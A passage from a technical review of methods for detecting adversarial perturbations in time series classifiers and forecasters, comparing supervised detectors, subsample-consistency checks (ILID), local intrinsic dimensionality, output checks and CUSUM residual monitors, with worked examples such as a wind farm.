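In *Detecting adversarial examples for time series classification and its performance evaluation*, Teraoka and Tamura (2021) used the UCR archive to train detectors on labelled normal and adversarial series. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar describe the three detectors from that paper. The first classifies series as normal or adversarial. The second gives each class in the dataset one normal and one adversarial label, so a dataset with n classes has 2n labels, and engine noise with the classes "fault" and "no fault" would have four. The third is an ensemble of the other two.

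Separate labels let a detector learn how an attack changes each class, which should help if the direction of the change depends on the class, as in the linear example. But they leave fewer training examples per label. The archive's 50-class dataset needs 100 labels.

According to Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar, this approach was more accurate in most cases than the 2020 one-class detector, which used sample entropy and detrended fluctuation analysis. Some of the improvement may come from fewer false alarms rather than more detected attacks, because the one-class detector was designed to flag about 10% of legitimate series and a detector trained on labels doesn't have to.

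### The same perturbation size on 55 datasets

Kim and colleagues used the same two kinds of features, computed at four window sizes, but trained an ordinary support vector machine on labelled legitimate and perturbed series. They attacked a fully connected network, a convolutional network and an LSTM on each of 55 UCR datasets, using FGSM and BIM with ε = 0.1. The "detection rates" they report are accuracies, so they reflect false alarms as well as missed attacks, and guessing would score 50%.

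The table shows the averages and five of the datasets, with FGSM first and BIM second:

| Dataset | Fully connected | Convolutional | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| OliveOil | 98% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| TwoLeadECG | 74% / 73% | 88% / 73% | 66% / 53% |
| LargeKitchenAppliances | 97% / 97% | 66% / 68% | 54% / 54% |
| Rock | 57% / 52% | 51% / 52% | 51% / 50% |
| PigArtPressure | 51% / 51% | 53% / 53% | 51% / 51% |
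| Average of 55 | 88% / 87% | 87% / 81% | 85% / 78% |

A perturbation with ε = 0.1 is therefore easy to detect on one dataset and almost impossible on another with the same features. The OliveOil series are smooth spectra, so a ripple of ±0.1 makes them much more irregular. On Rock and PigArtPressure, the series' own irregularity probably hides the change. The average detection rate at a given ε is therefore a poor predictor of how a detector would perform at a particular wind farm.

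Detection accuracy also depends on the attacked model. On the kitchen appliance data, accuracy against FGSM is 97% when that model is a fully connected network and 54% when it is an LSTM. FGSM changes each reading by exactly ±0.1 unless the gradient there is zero, so the difference must come from the signs of the changes or from which readings stayed the same. Both depend on the model's gradient. A defender who replaces the forecaster should therefore test the detector again, even if the data haven't changed.

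The averages may be too high for the archive as a whole, which now has 128 datasets. Kim and colleagues say that detection accuracy was better than chance on the 55 datasets in their table. If they chose the 55 for that reason, the averages omit the datasets on which detection did no better than chance.

In a further test, a detector trained on all the attacks in the study screened the inputs to each classifier. On average, FGSM got past the detector and fooled the classifier about 6% of the time, and BIM did so 7% to 16% of the time, depending on the model.

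Pialla and colleagues obtained much weaker results with a small convolutional network applied to the raw series. Its accuracy was 62% against BIM at the same ε of 0.1, and 55.7%, barely better than guessing, against the Carlini–Wagner attack.

The choice of datasets and attacked models could explain part of the gap between the two studies. The amount of training data is another likely reason. Pialla and colleagues trained each detector on 80% of one dataset's samples and their perturbed copies, and many UCR datasets are small. Their network had to learn from those examples that roughness matters, whereas sample entropy measures it directly. They suggest that a deeper network would have done better, although larger networks usually need more data.

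### Detecting and repairing mobile phone traffic

*Breaking Boundaries* (Ilbert and Zhang, 2023) combines a trained detector with a repair step and measures the effect on forecasts. It uses hourly call volumes from 100 mobile phone base stations in Milan, with seven weeks of data for training and one for testing. An LSTM predicts each hour's volume from the volumes 1, 2 and 24 hours earlier.

The attack is PGD with ten steps, and ε is expressed as a fraction of the training data's range. The scaled series have an average standard deviation of 0.26, so the tested values of ε, 0.1 to 0.4, are large changes of about 0.4 to 1.5 standard deviations. The attacker can alter any one, any two or all three of the readings.

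The detector is a convolutional network built from Inception modules, which apply filters of different widths in parallel, here one and three readings wide. Half of its training windows are legitimate, and it must flag a window even if only one reading has changed. A separate network, the denoiser, learns to restore perturbed windows to the originals by compressing and reconstructing them. The system applies it only to windows the detector flags.

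A detector trained at ε = 0.2 flagged the following shares of windows when the attacker perturbed every window in the test:

| ε in the test | One reading altered | Two altered | All three altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 69.2% | 70.4% | 54.6% |
| 0.3 | 67.6% | 69.0% | 56.5% |
| 0.2 | 64.2% | 65.0% | 41.3% |
| 0.15 | 60.8% | 58.4% | 39.3% |
| 0.1 | 54.4% | 49.8% | 39.6% |

The detector also flagged 38.8% of legitimate windows. With 100 stations reporting hourly, that is about 930 false alarms a day. Ilbert and Zhang attribute the high rate to the data's large natural variation.

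Three readings also give a detector little evidence to combine. In independent Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation, a test given the position and direction of the attacker's change would catch 69% of attacks at ε = 0.2 with this false alarm rate. The trained detector comes close, at 64%. Call volumes are partly predictable from hour to hour, so a detector that fully used this pattern could do better.

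When the attacker altered all three readings by up to 0.2, the detector flagged perturbed windows barely more often than legitimate ones. Ilbert and Zhang suggest that the detector relies on differences between readings, which hardly change if the whole window shifts up or down. A detector trained and tested at ε = 0.3 did even worse, flagging 31.7% of perturbed windows but 39.1% of legitimate ones.

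The paper reports much higher accuracy when only some of the windows are perturbed, but those figures are hard to interpret. If a share s of the windows is perturbed, a detector with detection rate D and false alarm rate F has an accuracy of

s·D + (1 − s)·(1 − F).

If a fixed detector judges each window separately, its accuracy on a mix of legitimate and perturbed windows always lies between its accuracy on only legitimate windows and its accuracy on only perturbed ones. The detector trained at ε = 0.3 scored 61% with no attack and 71% with one reading altered in every window, yet 87% when half of the windows were perturbed. Such a detector can't produce these three results.

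Batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using averages over a batch of windows, might explain the reported figures. Software normally fixes these averages after training. If it kept recalculating them during the test, each decision would depend on the other windows in the batch, and accuracy would probably be highest on the half-and-half mixture used in training. The figures fit this pattern, but the paper doesn't discuss it.

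### The effect on the forecasts

Denoising flagged windows raised the mean squared error on clean data by only 9%, from 0.0173 to 0.0188, although the system sent almost two in five clean windows through the denoiser. Ilbert and Zhang also tried sending flagged windows to a second forecaster trained only on perturbed data, which raised the clean error by 35%. Using that forecaster for every window almost tripled the clean error.

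Under attack, the benefit depended on how large and frequent the perturbations were. The table gives the mean squared error without a defence and with the detector and denoiser:

| Readings altered | ε = 0.1, 20% of windows: no defence | With defence | ε = 0.2, all windows: no defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.0183 | 0.0199 | 0.0290 | 0.0308 |
| Two | 0.0195 | 0.0204 | 0.0456 | 0.0382 |
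| Three | 0.0210 | 0.0216 | 0.0678 | 0.0553 |

Against the smaller, rarer attack, the defence made the forecasts worse in all three cases. When the attacker altered one reading, the defence with the detector trained at ε = 0.2 made the forecasts worse at every size tested, from 0.1 to 0.4, and at every share of perturbed windows. Ilbert and Zhang prefer this defence overall because it did best in most of their scenarios, but they acknowledge that robust models offer limited benefits when ε is very small.

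The defence reduced the error by 18% when the attacker altered all three readings by up to 0.2. The detector performed close to chance on those windows, so the improvement came from the denoiser. Sending a random 41% of the windows to the denoiser would probably have reduced the error about as much.

### Training at one size and testing at another

A defender has to choose ε for the training attacks without knowing what size the attacker will use. The known-direction test shows one consequence. A detector trained on equal numbers of legitimate and perturbed windows puts its threshold halfway between the two averages. In independent noise with T = 256, this gives:

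| ε in training | False alarm rate | Detected at 0.2σ | At 0.1σ | At 0.05σ | At 0.01σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2σ | 5% | 95% | 50% | 21% | 7% |
| 0.1σ | 21% | 99% | 79% | 50% | 26% |

The detector trained on small perturbations also catches large ones, but the detector trained on large perturbations misses many small ones. In this example, the two detectors measure the data along the same direction and differ only in their thresholds. Lowering the threshold of the detector trained on large perturbations would make it identical to the other, with the same false alarms. Training on smaller perturbations therefore doesn't make them easier to separate from legitimate data.

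Metzen and colleagues found the same asymmetry in images. Detectors trained at a large ε did not work well at a small one, but those trained at a small ε worked reasonably well at a large one. A deep detector may also learn to recognise patterns that only large perturbations produce, and a new threshold can't fix this.

On the phone traffic time series, the detector trained at ε = 0.2 caught 64.2% of attacks on a single reading at that size and 54.4% at half that size, which is closer to its false alarm rate of 38.8%. Ilbert and Zhang also tested a detector trained at 0.3 against attacks at 0.2. Compared with the detector trained at 0.2, it caught slightly more attacks on one reading (66.5%) and slightly fewer on two readings (62.6%). Both detectors had a false alarm rate of about 39%, so training at the same size as the attacks gave no consistent advantage.

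The smallest perturbation in that experiment was about 0.4 standard deviations, so the results can't show whether a detector trained at ε = 0.1σ would detect a change of 0.01σ. The theory gives little reason to expect that it would in noisy data.

A threshold learned from balanced data also needs adjusting when attacks are rare. If an attacker tampers with 1 window in 1,000, a window the detector scores at p = 0.9 has only about a 1% chance of being perturbed.

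### Attackers who know the detector

Ilbert and Zhang's attacker uses only the undefended forecaster to compute the perturbations and ignores the detector and denoiser, although they describe it as having the same information as the defender. The reported detection rates therefore don't measure worst-case performance.

A neural network detector has gradients, like the classifier it protects, so an attacker with access to both can look for a change that fools them together. Metzen and colleagues tested such an attacker and proposed a way to harden the detector. They generate new perturbed samples throughout training, rather than in advance, by attacking the classifier and the current version of the detector together. They perturb each sample with probability one-half and randomly vary how much weight the attack gives to each network. In practice, the training settled down without careful tuning,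 although in principle the detector and the attack could keep adapting to each other endlessly.

They also point out that access to the detector is a stronger assumption than access to the classifier, because a system often has to show users the classifier's output but can hide the detector's. Hiding it is weak protection, however, because perturbations computed for one network often fool another, as Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found for time series classifiers. An attacker might therefore train a substitute detector and develop perturbations against it.

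Hardening a detector against one adaptive attack doesn't guarantee that it will resist another. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten published methods for detecting adversarial images, including the one by Metzen and colleagues. Their work made it standard to test a defence with attacks tailored to the detector, but most of the image detectors that Tramèr examined four years later had still been tested only against fixed attacks.

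The same problem affects time series. With ε still at 0.1, Kim and colleagues reduced average detection accuracy to between 61% and 64% by using perturbations consistent with the series' local behaviour. The high averages for FGSM and BIM therefore can't be taken as a general detection rate for perturbations of that size.

A convincing test would include an attack not used in training, perturbations smaller than those in training, and an attacker who optimises against the detector and the protected model together. Results for that last attacker should be reported as the share of perturbed samples that both pass the detector and make the model fail. A low detection rate alone could exaggerate the danger, since avoiding detection may require weakening the perturbation's effect on the model.

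## Checking how the protected model reacts to the input

A perturbation can be too small to notice in the data, but it must still change the model's output to do harm. A defender can therefore run the protected model on the window and look for unusual behaviour, such as a forecast that changes sharply when some readings are missing.

Checking the protected model's reaction can't beat the limit set by the total variation distance. But unlike a general-purpose detector, this check is most sensitive to the most damaging changes, because the model responds most strongly to changes along the damaging direction.

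### Comparing forecasts from parts of a window

Ma and colleagues designed ILID, a detector for forecasters that accept inputs of any length, as many recent large models do. It needs only the model's forecasts, so it also works with commercial models that customers reach through an online service. It has four steps:

1. Split the window into interleaved subsamples, for example the odd-numbered and the even-numbered readings.
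2. Make a forecast from each subsample.
3. Calculate the similarity of each pair of forecasts and take the average.
4. Flag the window if the average falls below a threshold, which comes from legitimate windows alone.

The usual measure of similarity is the Pearson correlation. For two forecasts a and b with means ā and b̄, it is

r = Σₜ (a(t) − ā)(b(t) − b̄) / √( Σₜ (a(t) − ā)² · Σₜ (b(t) − b̄)² ).

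It equals 1 if one forecast is a rising straight-line function of the other, and −1 if it is a falling one.

Suppose a wind farm's last eight reports rise steadily from 40 to 47 MW, and a simple forecaster extends the straight line through the last two readings. An attacker may change each reading by up to 3 MW, or 0.12 standard deviations. The attacker raises the seventh reading from 46 to 49 and lowers the eighth from 47 to 44, but leaves the others unchanged because this forecaster doesn't use them.

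| Input | Last two readings, legitimate | Forecast | Last two readings, perturbed | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full window | 46, 47 | 48, 49, 50 | 49, 44 | 39, 34, 29 |
| Odd readings | 44, 46 | 48, 50, 52 | 44, 49 | 54, 59, 64 |
| Even readings | 45, 47 | 49, 51, 53 | 45, 44 | 43, 42, 41 |

Without the attack, both subsample forecasts rise and their correlation is 1. With the attack, one rises and the other falls, so the correlation is −1 and ILID flags the window.

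The attack works on the full window because it moves two neighbouring readings in opposite directions. The split puts those readings in different subsamples, so the third forecast value moves by only 12 MW in each subsample, compared with 21 MW in the full window. A gradient attack on a real forecaster relies on many such combinations. It chooses the sign of each change according to the gradient for the full window. Removing half of the readings alters that gradient, so the remaining changes no longer all push the forecast the same way.

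ILID compares the subsample forecasts only with each other, not with the forecast from the full window. If a perturbation lost its effect on every subsample, the forecasts would agree and ILID would accept the window. ILID detects a perturbation only if it changes the subsample forecasts differently. Rough perturbations tend to do this because they change neighbouring readings by different amounts, but smooth ones may not. For example, adding 3 MW to all eight readings raises every forecast by 3 MW and leaves the correlation at 1. ILID therefore probably shares the weakness of frequency-based detectors to smooth attacks, but Ma and colleagues did not test any.

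### When legitimate forecasts disagree

Fast cycles can make legitimate subsamples look different. If a wind farm's output alternates between 10 and 20 MW with each reading, one subsample contains only readings of 10 MW and the other only readings of 20 MW. Sudden shifts have a similar effect. If the turbines shut down just before the last reading, only one subsample contains the drop.

Even a slow cycle lowers the correlation somewhat, because the subsamples start at different times. If each subsample takes every fourth hourly reading, the first and last start three hours apart. For a pure daily cycle, their forecasts are then an eighth of a cycle out of step, and their correlation over whole days is cos 45°, or 0.71. Subsamples of odd and even readings start only one hour apart, so their correlation is 0.97. This may be why Ma and colleagues' threshold for Romanian electricity data fell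 from 0.89 with every second reading to 0.77 with every third and 0.69 with every fourth.

On a live stream, the defender can start with a simpler consistency check by storing each reading on arrival and rejecting any later window that gives a different value for it. Su and colleagues point out that many attacks perturb each window separately, and this check would expose them.

### Results on energy data

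Ma and colleagues tested ILID with three forecasters. TimeGPT is a commercial model trained on a large collection of time series. TimesFM is a public model from Google, trained on 100 billion time points. TimeLLM converts a series into a form that an existing language model can process. They used hourly data on transformer oil temperatures from China (ETTh2), electricity demand in northern Illinois (NI) and electricity consumption in Romania.

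The table shows the results against a black-box attack, which needs only query access to the model. The ranges for TimeGPT cover subsamples of every second, third or fourth reading. The other two models used every third reading, except TimeLLM on the Illinois data, which used every fourth.

| Forecaster | Data | Legitimate windows tested | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeGPT | ETTh2 | 66 | 0–4.5% | 0–3.0% |
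| TimeGPT | Romania | 82 | 0% | 3.7–7.3% |
| TimeGPT | Illinois | 134 | 0.7–5.2% | 0.7–4.5% |
| TimeLLM | ETTh2 | 69 | 7.2% | 8.7% |
| TimeLLM | Romania | 99 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| TimeLLM | Illinois | 113 | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| TimesFM | ETTh2 | about 100 | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| TimesFM | Romania | about 100 | 0% | 0% |
| TimesFM | Illinois | about 100 | 3.9% | 1.0% |

These are good results for a detector built without examples of attacks, but the samples are small. The 3.0% miss rate on ETTh2 is two missed windows out of 66, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 10.5%. Even with zero misses in 100 windows, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%.

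The thresholds also depend on very few windows. Ma and colleagues usually used the second-lowest similarity among the legitimate windows they set aside as the threshold, which allows one false alarm among those windows. With n such windows, they report a false alarm rate of 1/n, but the expected rate on new data is 2/(n + 1). For TimeLLM on ETTh2, that is 2.9% instead of 1.4%. The test produced five false alarms in 69 windows, or 7.2%. Five or more would occur about one time in ten even if the data had not changed.

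Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, a study of image detectors, use a rule that avoids this bias. If higher scores are more suspicious and α is the desired false alarm rate, the threshold is the k-th lowest of n legitimate scores, with

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

This keeps the average false alarm rate at or below α, provided that new legitimate data resemble the old. With 69 windows, the lowest rate it can guarantee is 1/70, or 1.4%. In the original test, a threshold set for 5% produced 5.6% false alarms on new images. When the images changed severely, the method could flag far too many legitimate ones until it was recalibrated on legitimate images of the new kind. A wind farm would face the same problem when the season changes.

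Accepting more false alarms reduced the misses. For TimesFM on ETTh2, with subsamples of odd and even readings, Ma and colleagues tried three thresholds:

| Intended false alarm rate | Actual false alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% | 8.7% |
| 2% | 3.9% | 7.8% |
| 3% | 5.8% | 2.9% |

They also updated the threshold during use. Each time a window was accepted, its similarity replaced the oldest one on record. On the Illinois data, the miss rate fell from 6.8% to 3.9%, but the false alarm rate rose from 1.0% to 2.9%. The increase in false alarms is unsurprising because only accepted windows enter the record, so the lowest legitimate similarities gradually drop out and the threshold tends to rise.

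The choice of similarity measure may matter more. The Pearson correlation does not measure differences in the level and scale of two forecasts. When Ma and colleagues used a similarity based on ordinary distance instead, the miss rate on the Illinois data fell from 6.8% to 1.0%, with no false alarms. But they used the Pearson correlation in most of their tests, so those results may understate how well the method can work.

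### The attacks and their size

The black-box attack comes from *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). The attacker adds a small random signal to the window and measures whether the forecast moves towards a target series of random noise. The attacker then divides the change in the loss by the signal at each time step to roughly estimate the gradient, and moves every reading by ε according to the sign of that estimate.

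With one random signal, this estimate contains little information because the change in the loss is a single number. The signs of the perturbation are either those of the random signal or their exact reverse. The attack still usually did more damage than Gaussian noise of the same strength, so even this limited choice of direction matters. But the perturbation is as rough as random noise, which should favour ILID. Ma and colleagues compared perturbed windows only with untouched ones, not with windows containing random noise of the same size, so their tests don't establish whether a noisy meter would also set off the alarm.

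A white-box attacker, who has the model and its gradients, can tune the perturbation much more closely. Ma and colleagues tested three such attacks on TimesFM with the Illinois data, trying to push every forecast towards zero. The false alarm rate was 3.9% throughout:

| Attack | Mean squared forecast error | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.182 | – |
| Black-box | 0.330 | 1% |
| FGSM | 0.454 | 0% |
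| BIM | 0.628 | 0% |
| PGD | 0.673 | 1% |

PGD added more than three times as much error as the black-box attack but was no harder to detect. This supports the idea behind ILID, since a perturbation with a larger effect on the model should also disturb the subsample forecasts more.

All of these attacks used a perturbation scale of 0.2, whose unit Ma and colleagues don't state. Their error figures imply that the series had variances of roughly 0.7 to 1.4, so they probably standardised the data. In that case, 0.2 is about a fifth of a standard deviation (5 MW at the wind farm) and twice the ε of 0.1 common in other studies. Liu, Jiang and colleagues set their perturbations at 2% of each dataset's mean, which would be 0.8 MW at the wind farm.

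Ma and colleagues did not test smaller scales, but a simple calculation suggests what might happen. Suppose that two subsample forecasts share a pattern with a variance of 1, and that at ε = 0.2 the attack adds an unrelated error with a variance of 1 to each. Their correlation is then 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. If the forecasts respond in proportion to ε, the variance of the error falls with its square:

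| ε | Variance of the added error | Correlation | Flagged at a threshold of 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.80 | Yes |
| 0.05 | 0.0625 | 0.94 | No |
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.998 | No |

Halving ε brings the correlation much closer to its normal value and also reduces the damage to the forecast. This link between the two is the main advantage of checking the model instead of the data.

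Ma and colleagues also tested a sparse attack that changed only 40% of the readings. It affected the forecasts slightly less than the attack that changed every reading. ILID missed 1.0% of the windows under the sparse attack and 1.9% under the full attack, a difference of one window in a test of about 100. Ma and colleagues suggest that the sparse attack is easier to catch because it needs a larger change at each altered step.

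Ma and colleagues describe the sparse attack as adaptive, but it doesn't optimise against ILID. An attacker targeting ILID would look for changes that spoil the full forecast while keeping the subsample forecasts similar. Choosing the subsamples at random makes this harder, though the attacker could optimise for the average over many possible choices. In Ma and colleagues' method, the subsamples also stay fixed once chosen, which gives a patient attacker time to discover them.

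### Missed attacks that did no harm

If ILID responds to the effect on the model, the attacks it misses should tend to be harmless. Ma and colleagues checked this by comparing the forecast error on missed windows before and after the attack. They conclude that about 30% of the missed attacks had no harmful effect.

The paper's text gives nine missed windows for the Illinois data, but its table lists only six. The table has 21 rows across all three datasets, and neither error measure rose in seven of them, or a third, which is close to the published figure. Two rows from different datasets contain the same four error values, so one is probably a copying mistake.

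The remaining two-thirds did harm, some of it severe. In one Illinois window, the squared error rose from 0.22 to 1.77. Averaging the rows for each dataset gives the following comparison with all windows in the main tests:

| Data and forecaster | Missed windows | Harmless | Squared error on missed windows, before → after | Squared error on all windows, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, TimesFM | 6 | 2 | 0.45 → 0.96 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
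| ETTh2, TimesFM | 9 | 3 | 0.12 → 0.26 | 0.12 → 0.18 |
| Romania, TimeLLM | 6 | 2 | 0.26 → 0.35 | 0.29 → 0.48 |

On two of the three datasets, the missed attacks raised the error by more than the average attack did. The counts are small, and the rows may come from several detector settings, since the table lists six misses for Romania where the main test had two. Still, these results don't suggest that ILID mainly misses weak attacks. To support that claim, Ma and colleagues would also need the share of harmless attacks among those that ILID caught. If a third of those were harmless too, ILID would be no more likely to miss a harmless attack than a damaging one.

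### Local intrinsic dimensionality

A defender with full access to the model can also examine its internal layers. A small but harmful perturbation must grow as it passes through the network, so it may be easier to detect in a late layer than in the input data.

One measure for this purpose is local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. On a line, doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat surface it quadruples it, and in m dimensions it multiplies it by 2^m. If F(r) is the share of the data within distance r of a point, then

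LID = lim r→0 of r·F′(r) / F(r).

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, a different team from the designers of ILID, estimate it from the distances r₁ to r_k to the k nearest neighbours:

LID ≈ −[ (1/k) · Σᵢ ln(rᵢ / r_k) ]⁻¹.

The estimate is high when all the neighbours are about equally far away. This is typical of a point that lies slightly off the surface on which legitimate data sit. Suppose that four neighbours lie along a line at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an attacker moves the point sideways, away from the line:

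| Distance moved | Distances to the four neighbours | Estimated LID |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 2.00, 3.00, 4.00 | 1.69 |
| 0.3 | 1.04, 2.02, 3.01, 4.01 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 1.41, 2.24, 3.16, 4.12 | 2.05 |
| 3 | 3.16, 3.61, 4.24, 5.00 | 4.21 |

A move of 3 more than doubles the estimate, but a move of 0.3 hardly changes it. *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations* (Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues, 2021) derives upper and lower limits on the LID of a perturbed point and finds that the lower limit in particular tends to rise with the size of the perturbation. This explains why large perturbations stand out, but it helps little in detecting small ones unless the network has already magnified them.

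Ma, Li and colleagues calculate the LID of an image at every layer and train a classifier on the results. As few as 100 comparison images and 20 neighbours can be enough. The training data include perturbed images, untouched images and images with random noise of the same magnitude as the attack, and the classifier learns to accept the noisy ones. The ILID tests lack this control. The LID of perturbed and legitimate images differed more in deeper layers.

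The need for perturbed training examples is a serious weakness. Yun and colleagues tested LID against PGD on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with ε = 0.02 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. LID's AUC was 0.98 when the training data included that attack and 0.53, barely better than guessing, when it didn't.

### Layer-based scores and perturbation size

Yun and colleagues' own detector needs only legitimate images. It combines two scores, both based on how the protected network processes a single image.

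The first, recovery testing, uses small auxiliary networks that learn to reconstruct each earlier layer from the last one. If z_k is the output of layer k, z_L that of the last layer and R_k the auxiliary network, the reconstruction error is

e_k = ‖z_k − R_k(z_L)‖².

The score depends on the average error and on how unevenly the error is spread across the layers. Yun and colleagues had found that attacks often cause a sudden jump at a few layers. At least one layer magnified the change beyond its normal limit in 87.5% of attacked images, compared with 3.6% of images altered by cropping, flipping or random noise.

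The second score, logit-layer testing, resembles ILID more closely. It applies mild, learned transformations to the image and divides the change in the network's output by the change in its intermediate layers. A high score means that a modest change in those layers has an unusually large effect on the prediction.

Yun and colleagues varied the perturbation size ε from 0.01 to 0.1 on small photographs, using four attacks and a 110-layer network. As ε increased, the AUC of recovery testing generally rose, while that of logit-layer testing often fell. The AUC of the combined score also generally rose, and it varied more smoothly than either.

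They don't explain the fall, but the position of the class boundary is a plausible cause. A small perturbation may carry an image only just across the boundary, so a slight transformation can change the prediction again. A large perturbation can push the image deep into the wrong class, where the prediction is stable. This suggests some checks on a classifier may work best against small perturbations. The same may hold for time series classifiers, but a forecaster has no class boundary. Its output usually shifts gradually, so a smaller perturbation should produce a weaker response to the check.

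Even this detector, whose AUC was above 0.99 against several ordinary attacks, was vulnerable to an attacker who optimised against it. Under such an attack, with ε = 8/255 and a false alarm rate of 5%, the system correctly classified or flagged only 21% to 23% of images.

### A comparison on industrial and IoT data

*Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS* (Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues, 2025) compares checks on a model's output with other detectors. The protected models classify records as normal or anomalous, and the attacker wants an anomalous record to pass as normal. One dataset has six values for each electric vehicle charging session. The other has 11 values per record from a simulated clean room, including temperature, humidity and air quality. Each record is much shorter than the input window of a forecasting model.

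The attacker computes perturbations on a substitute neural network and applies them to six other models. The perturbations range in size from 0.01 to 0.91, on a scale the paper doesn't specify.

The output checks simplify a record by rounding its values, sorting them into bins or averaging them over three seconds. They then compare the model's class probabilities before (P) and after (Q), using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

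D = Σ P · ln(P / Q).

The check flags a record as perturbed if D exceeds 0.1. If the probability of "normal" falls from 90% to 80%, D is 0.04 and the record passes. If it falls to 70%, D is 0.12 and the check flags the record.

The table gives the range of F1 scores across attacks and, for methods that depend on the protected model, across the six models. MANDA checks whether a model's output fits the nearby training data and how much its confidence varies under small changes:

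| Detector | Charging sessions | Clean room |
|---|---|---|
| Output checks | 0.08–0.52 | 0.00–0.79 |
| MANDA | 0.22–0.44 | 0.00–0.57 |
| Isolation forest, trained without attacks | 0.33–0.34 | 0.40–0.42 |
| Reconstruction network, trained without attacks | 0.35–0.36 | 0.28 |
| Neural network trained on attacks | 0.85–0.92 | 0.62–0.66 |
| Decision trees trained on attacks | 0.93–0.95 | 0.99 |

The detectors trained on perturbed examples did far better than the output checks, even against attacks that were not in their training data. Some output checks reached an accuracy of about 85% while catching few attacks, which suggests only around 15% of the records were perturbed. Flagging every record as perturbed would then give an F1 of about 0.26, higher than most of the output checks achieved on the charging data.

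The results of an output check also depended heavily on the protected model. In the clean room, rounding to 16 levels scored up to 0.79 with one tree-based model and only 0.14 with another. Meskini and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1 for every model, whereas ILID uses legitimate data to set a threshold for each model and dataset. This may explain some of the difference between the two studies.

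The comparison is also somewhat unfair to output checks, because many of the perturbations probably did no harm. On the charging data, one of the protected models caught 92% of anomalies without an attack and still caught about 84% at a perturbation size of 0.11. Most of the perturbed records therefore kept their correct label. An output check has little to detect in such cases, but each one still counts as a miss in the F1 score. A detector trained on perturbed data can recognise tampering whether or not it affects the model.

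Meskini and colleagues rate the output checks as inefficient and MANDA as poor on the resources it needs to run. The trained detectors used 2.5% to 3% of the processor and took less than a ten-thousandth of a second. The reported energy use, under 0.00004 kWh, must cover a longer operation, because using that much energy in a ten-thousandth of a second would require 1.4 megawatts.

ILID's cost depends mainly on the price of a forecast. Ma and colleagues paid $99 a month for 10,000 TimeGPT requests. Including the ordinary forecasts, a wind farm that checks 96 windows a day would need about 8,600 requests a month with two subsamples per window. With four, it would need 14,400, more than the plan allows.

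## Accumulating weak evidence over time

A detector that judges each window separately ignores evidence from earlier windows. An attacker who wants to mislead an operator for weeks has to keep tampering, and changes that are always in the same direction add up. If the attacker adds the same bias δ to every reading, summing the readings is equivalent to a known-direction test, whose separation grows with the square root of the number of readings. If the noise is independent with standard deviation σ, and δ = 0.1σ, the separation rises from 1.6 standard deviations after 256 readings to 10 after 10,000.

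The operator doesn't know when an attack will begin, so a monitor has to update its evidence with every reading instead of adding up one fixed stretch of data. It has to raise an alarm as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

### Residual monitors and the chi-squared test

Industrial control systems often compare each measurement with a prediction. *Grounds for Suspicion* (Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated chemical reactor in which a controller keeps the liquid at a set level. A monitor predicts the level from the control signals, past measurements and a mathematical model of the reactor, then subtracts the prediction from the reported level to get the residual. When an attacker slowly lowered the reported level relative to the true one, the controller let the reactor fill until it overflowed, and the monitor raised no alarm beforehand.

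Bonczek and Bezzo (2021), in *Detection of Hidden Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe the standard test for such a monitor. If r is the list of residuals from s sensors at one step and Σ is their normal covariance matrix, the test measure is

z = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r.

When there is no attack and the noise is Gaussian, z follows a chi-squared distribution with mean s and variance 2s. The monitor raises an alarm when z exceeds a threshold, which the operator chooses based on an acceptable false alarm rate.

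With one sensor, z is (r/σ)², where σ is now the standard deviation of the residual. For a false alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is 3.84, so the monitor flags residuals beyond ±1.96σ. A bias of 0.1σ raises the mean of z from 1 to 1.01, a small change compared with z's standard deviation of 1.41. The share of steps with an alarm rises from 5.0% to 5.1%, and a bias of 1σ raises it only to 17%.

Some monitors sum z over the last J steps, as described in *Security against false data injection attack in cyber-physical systems* (Chattopadhyay and Mitra, 2018). This is the energy test applied to residuals, and it helps surprisingly little. After 10,000 steps, a bias of 0.1σ shifts the sum of squares by 0.7 standard deviations and the sum of the residuals themselves by 10.

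### The CUSUM statistic

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced, adds up residuals with their signs. For a bias δ in a known direction, it starts at S(0) = 0 and computes

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + (δ/σ²)·(r(t) − δ/2)).

The new term is the logarithm of how many times more likely the residual is with the bias than without it. Residuals above δ/2 raise S, and lower ones reduce it. Keeping S at or above zero prevents a long quiet period from building up a negative total that would delay a later alarm. The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h.

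In the following example, σ = 1 and δ = 1, so each step adds r − 0.5. The attacker adds 1 to every residual from step 5 onwards:

| Step | Residual without attack | Residual received | Received residual − 0.5 | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 6 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 |
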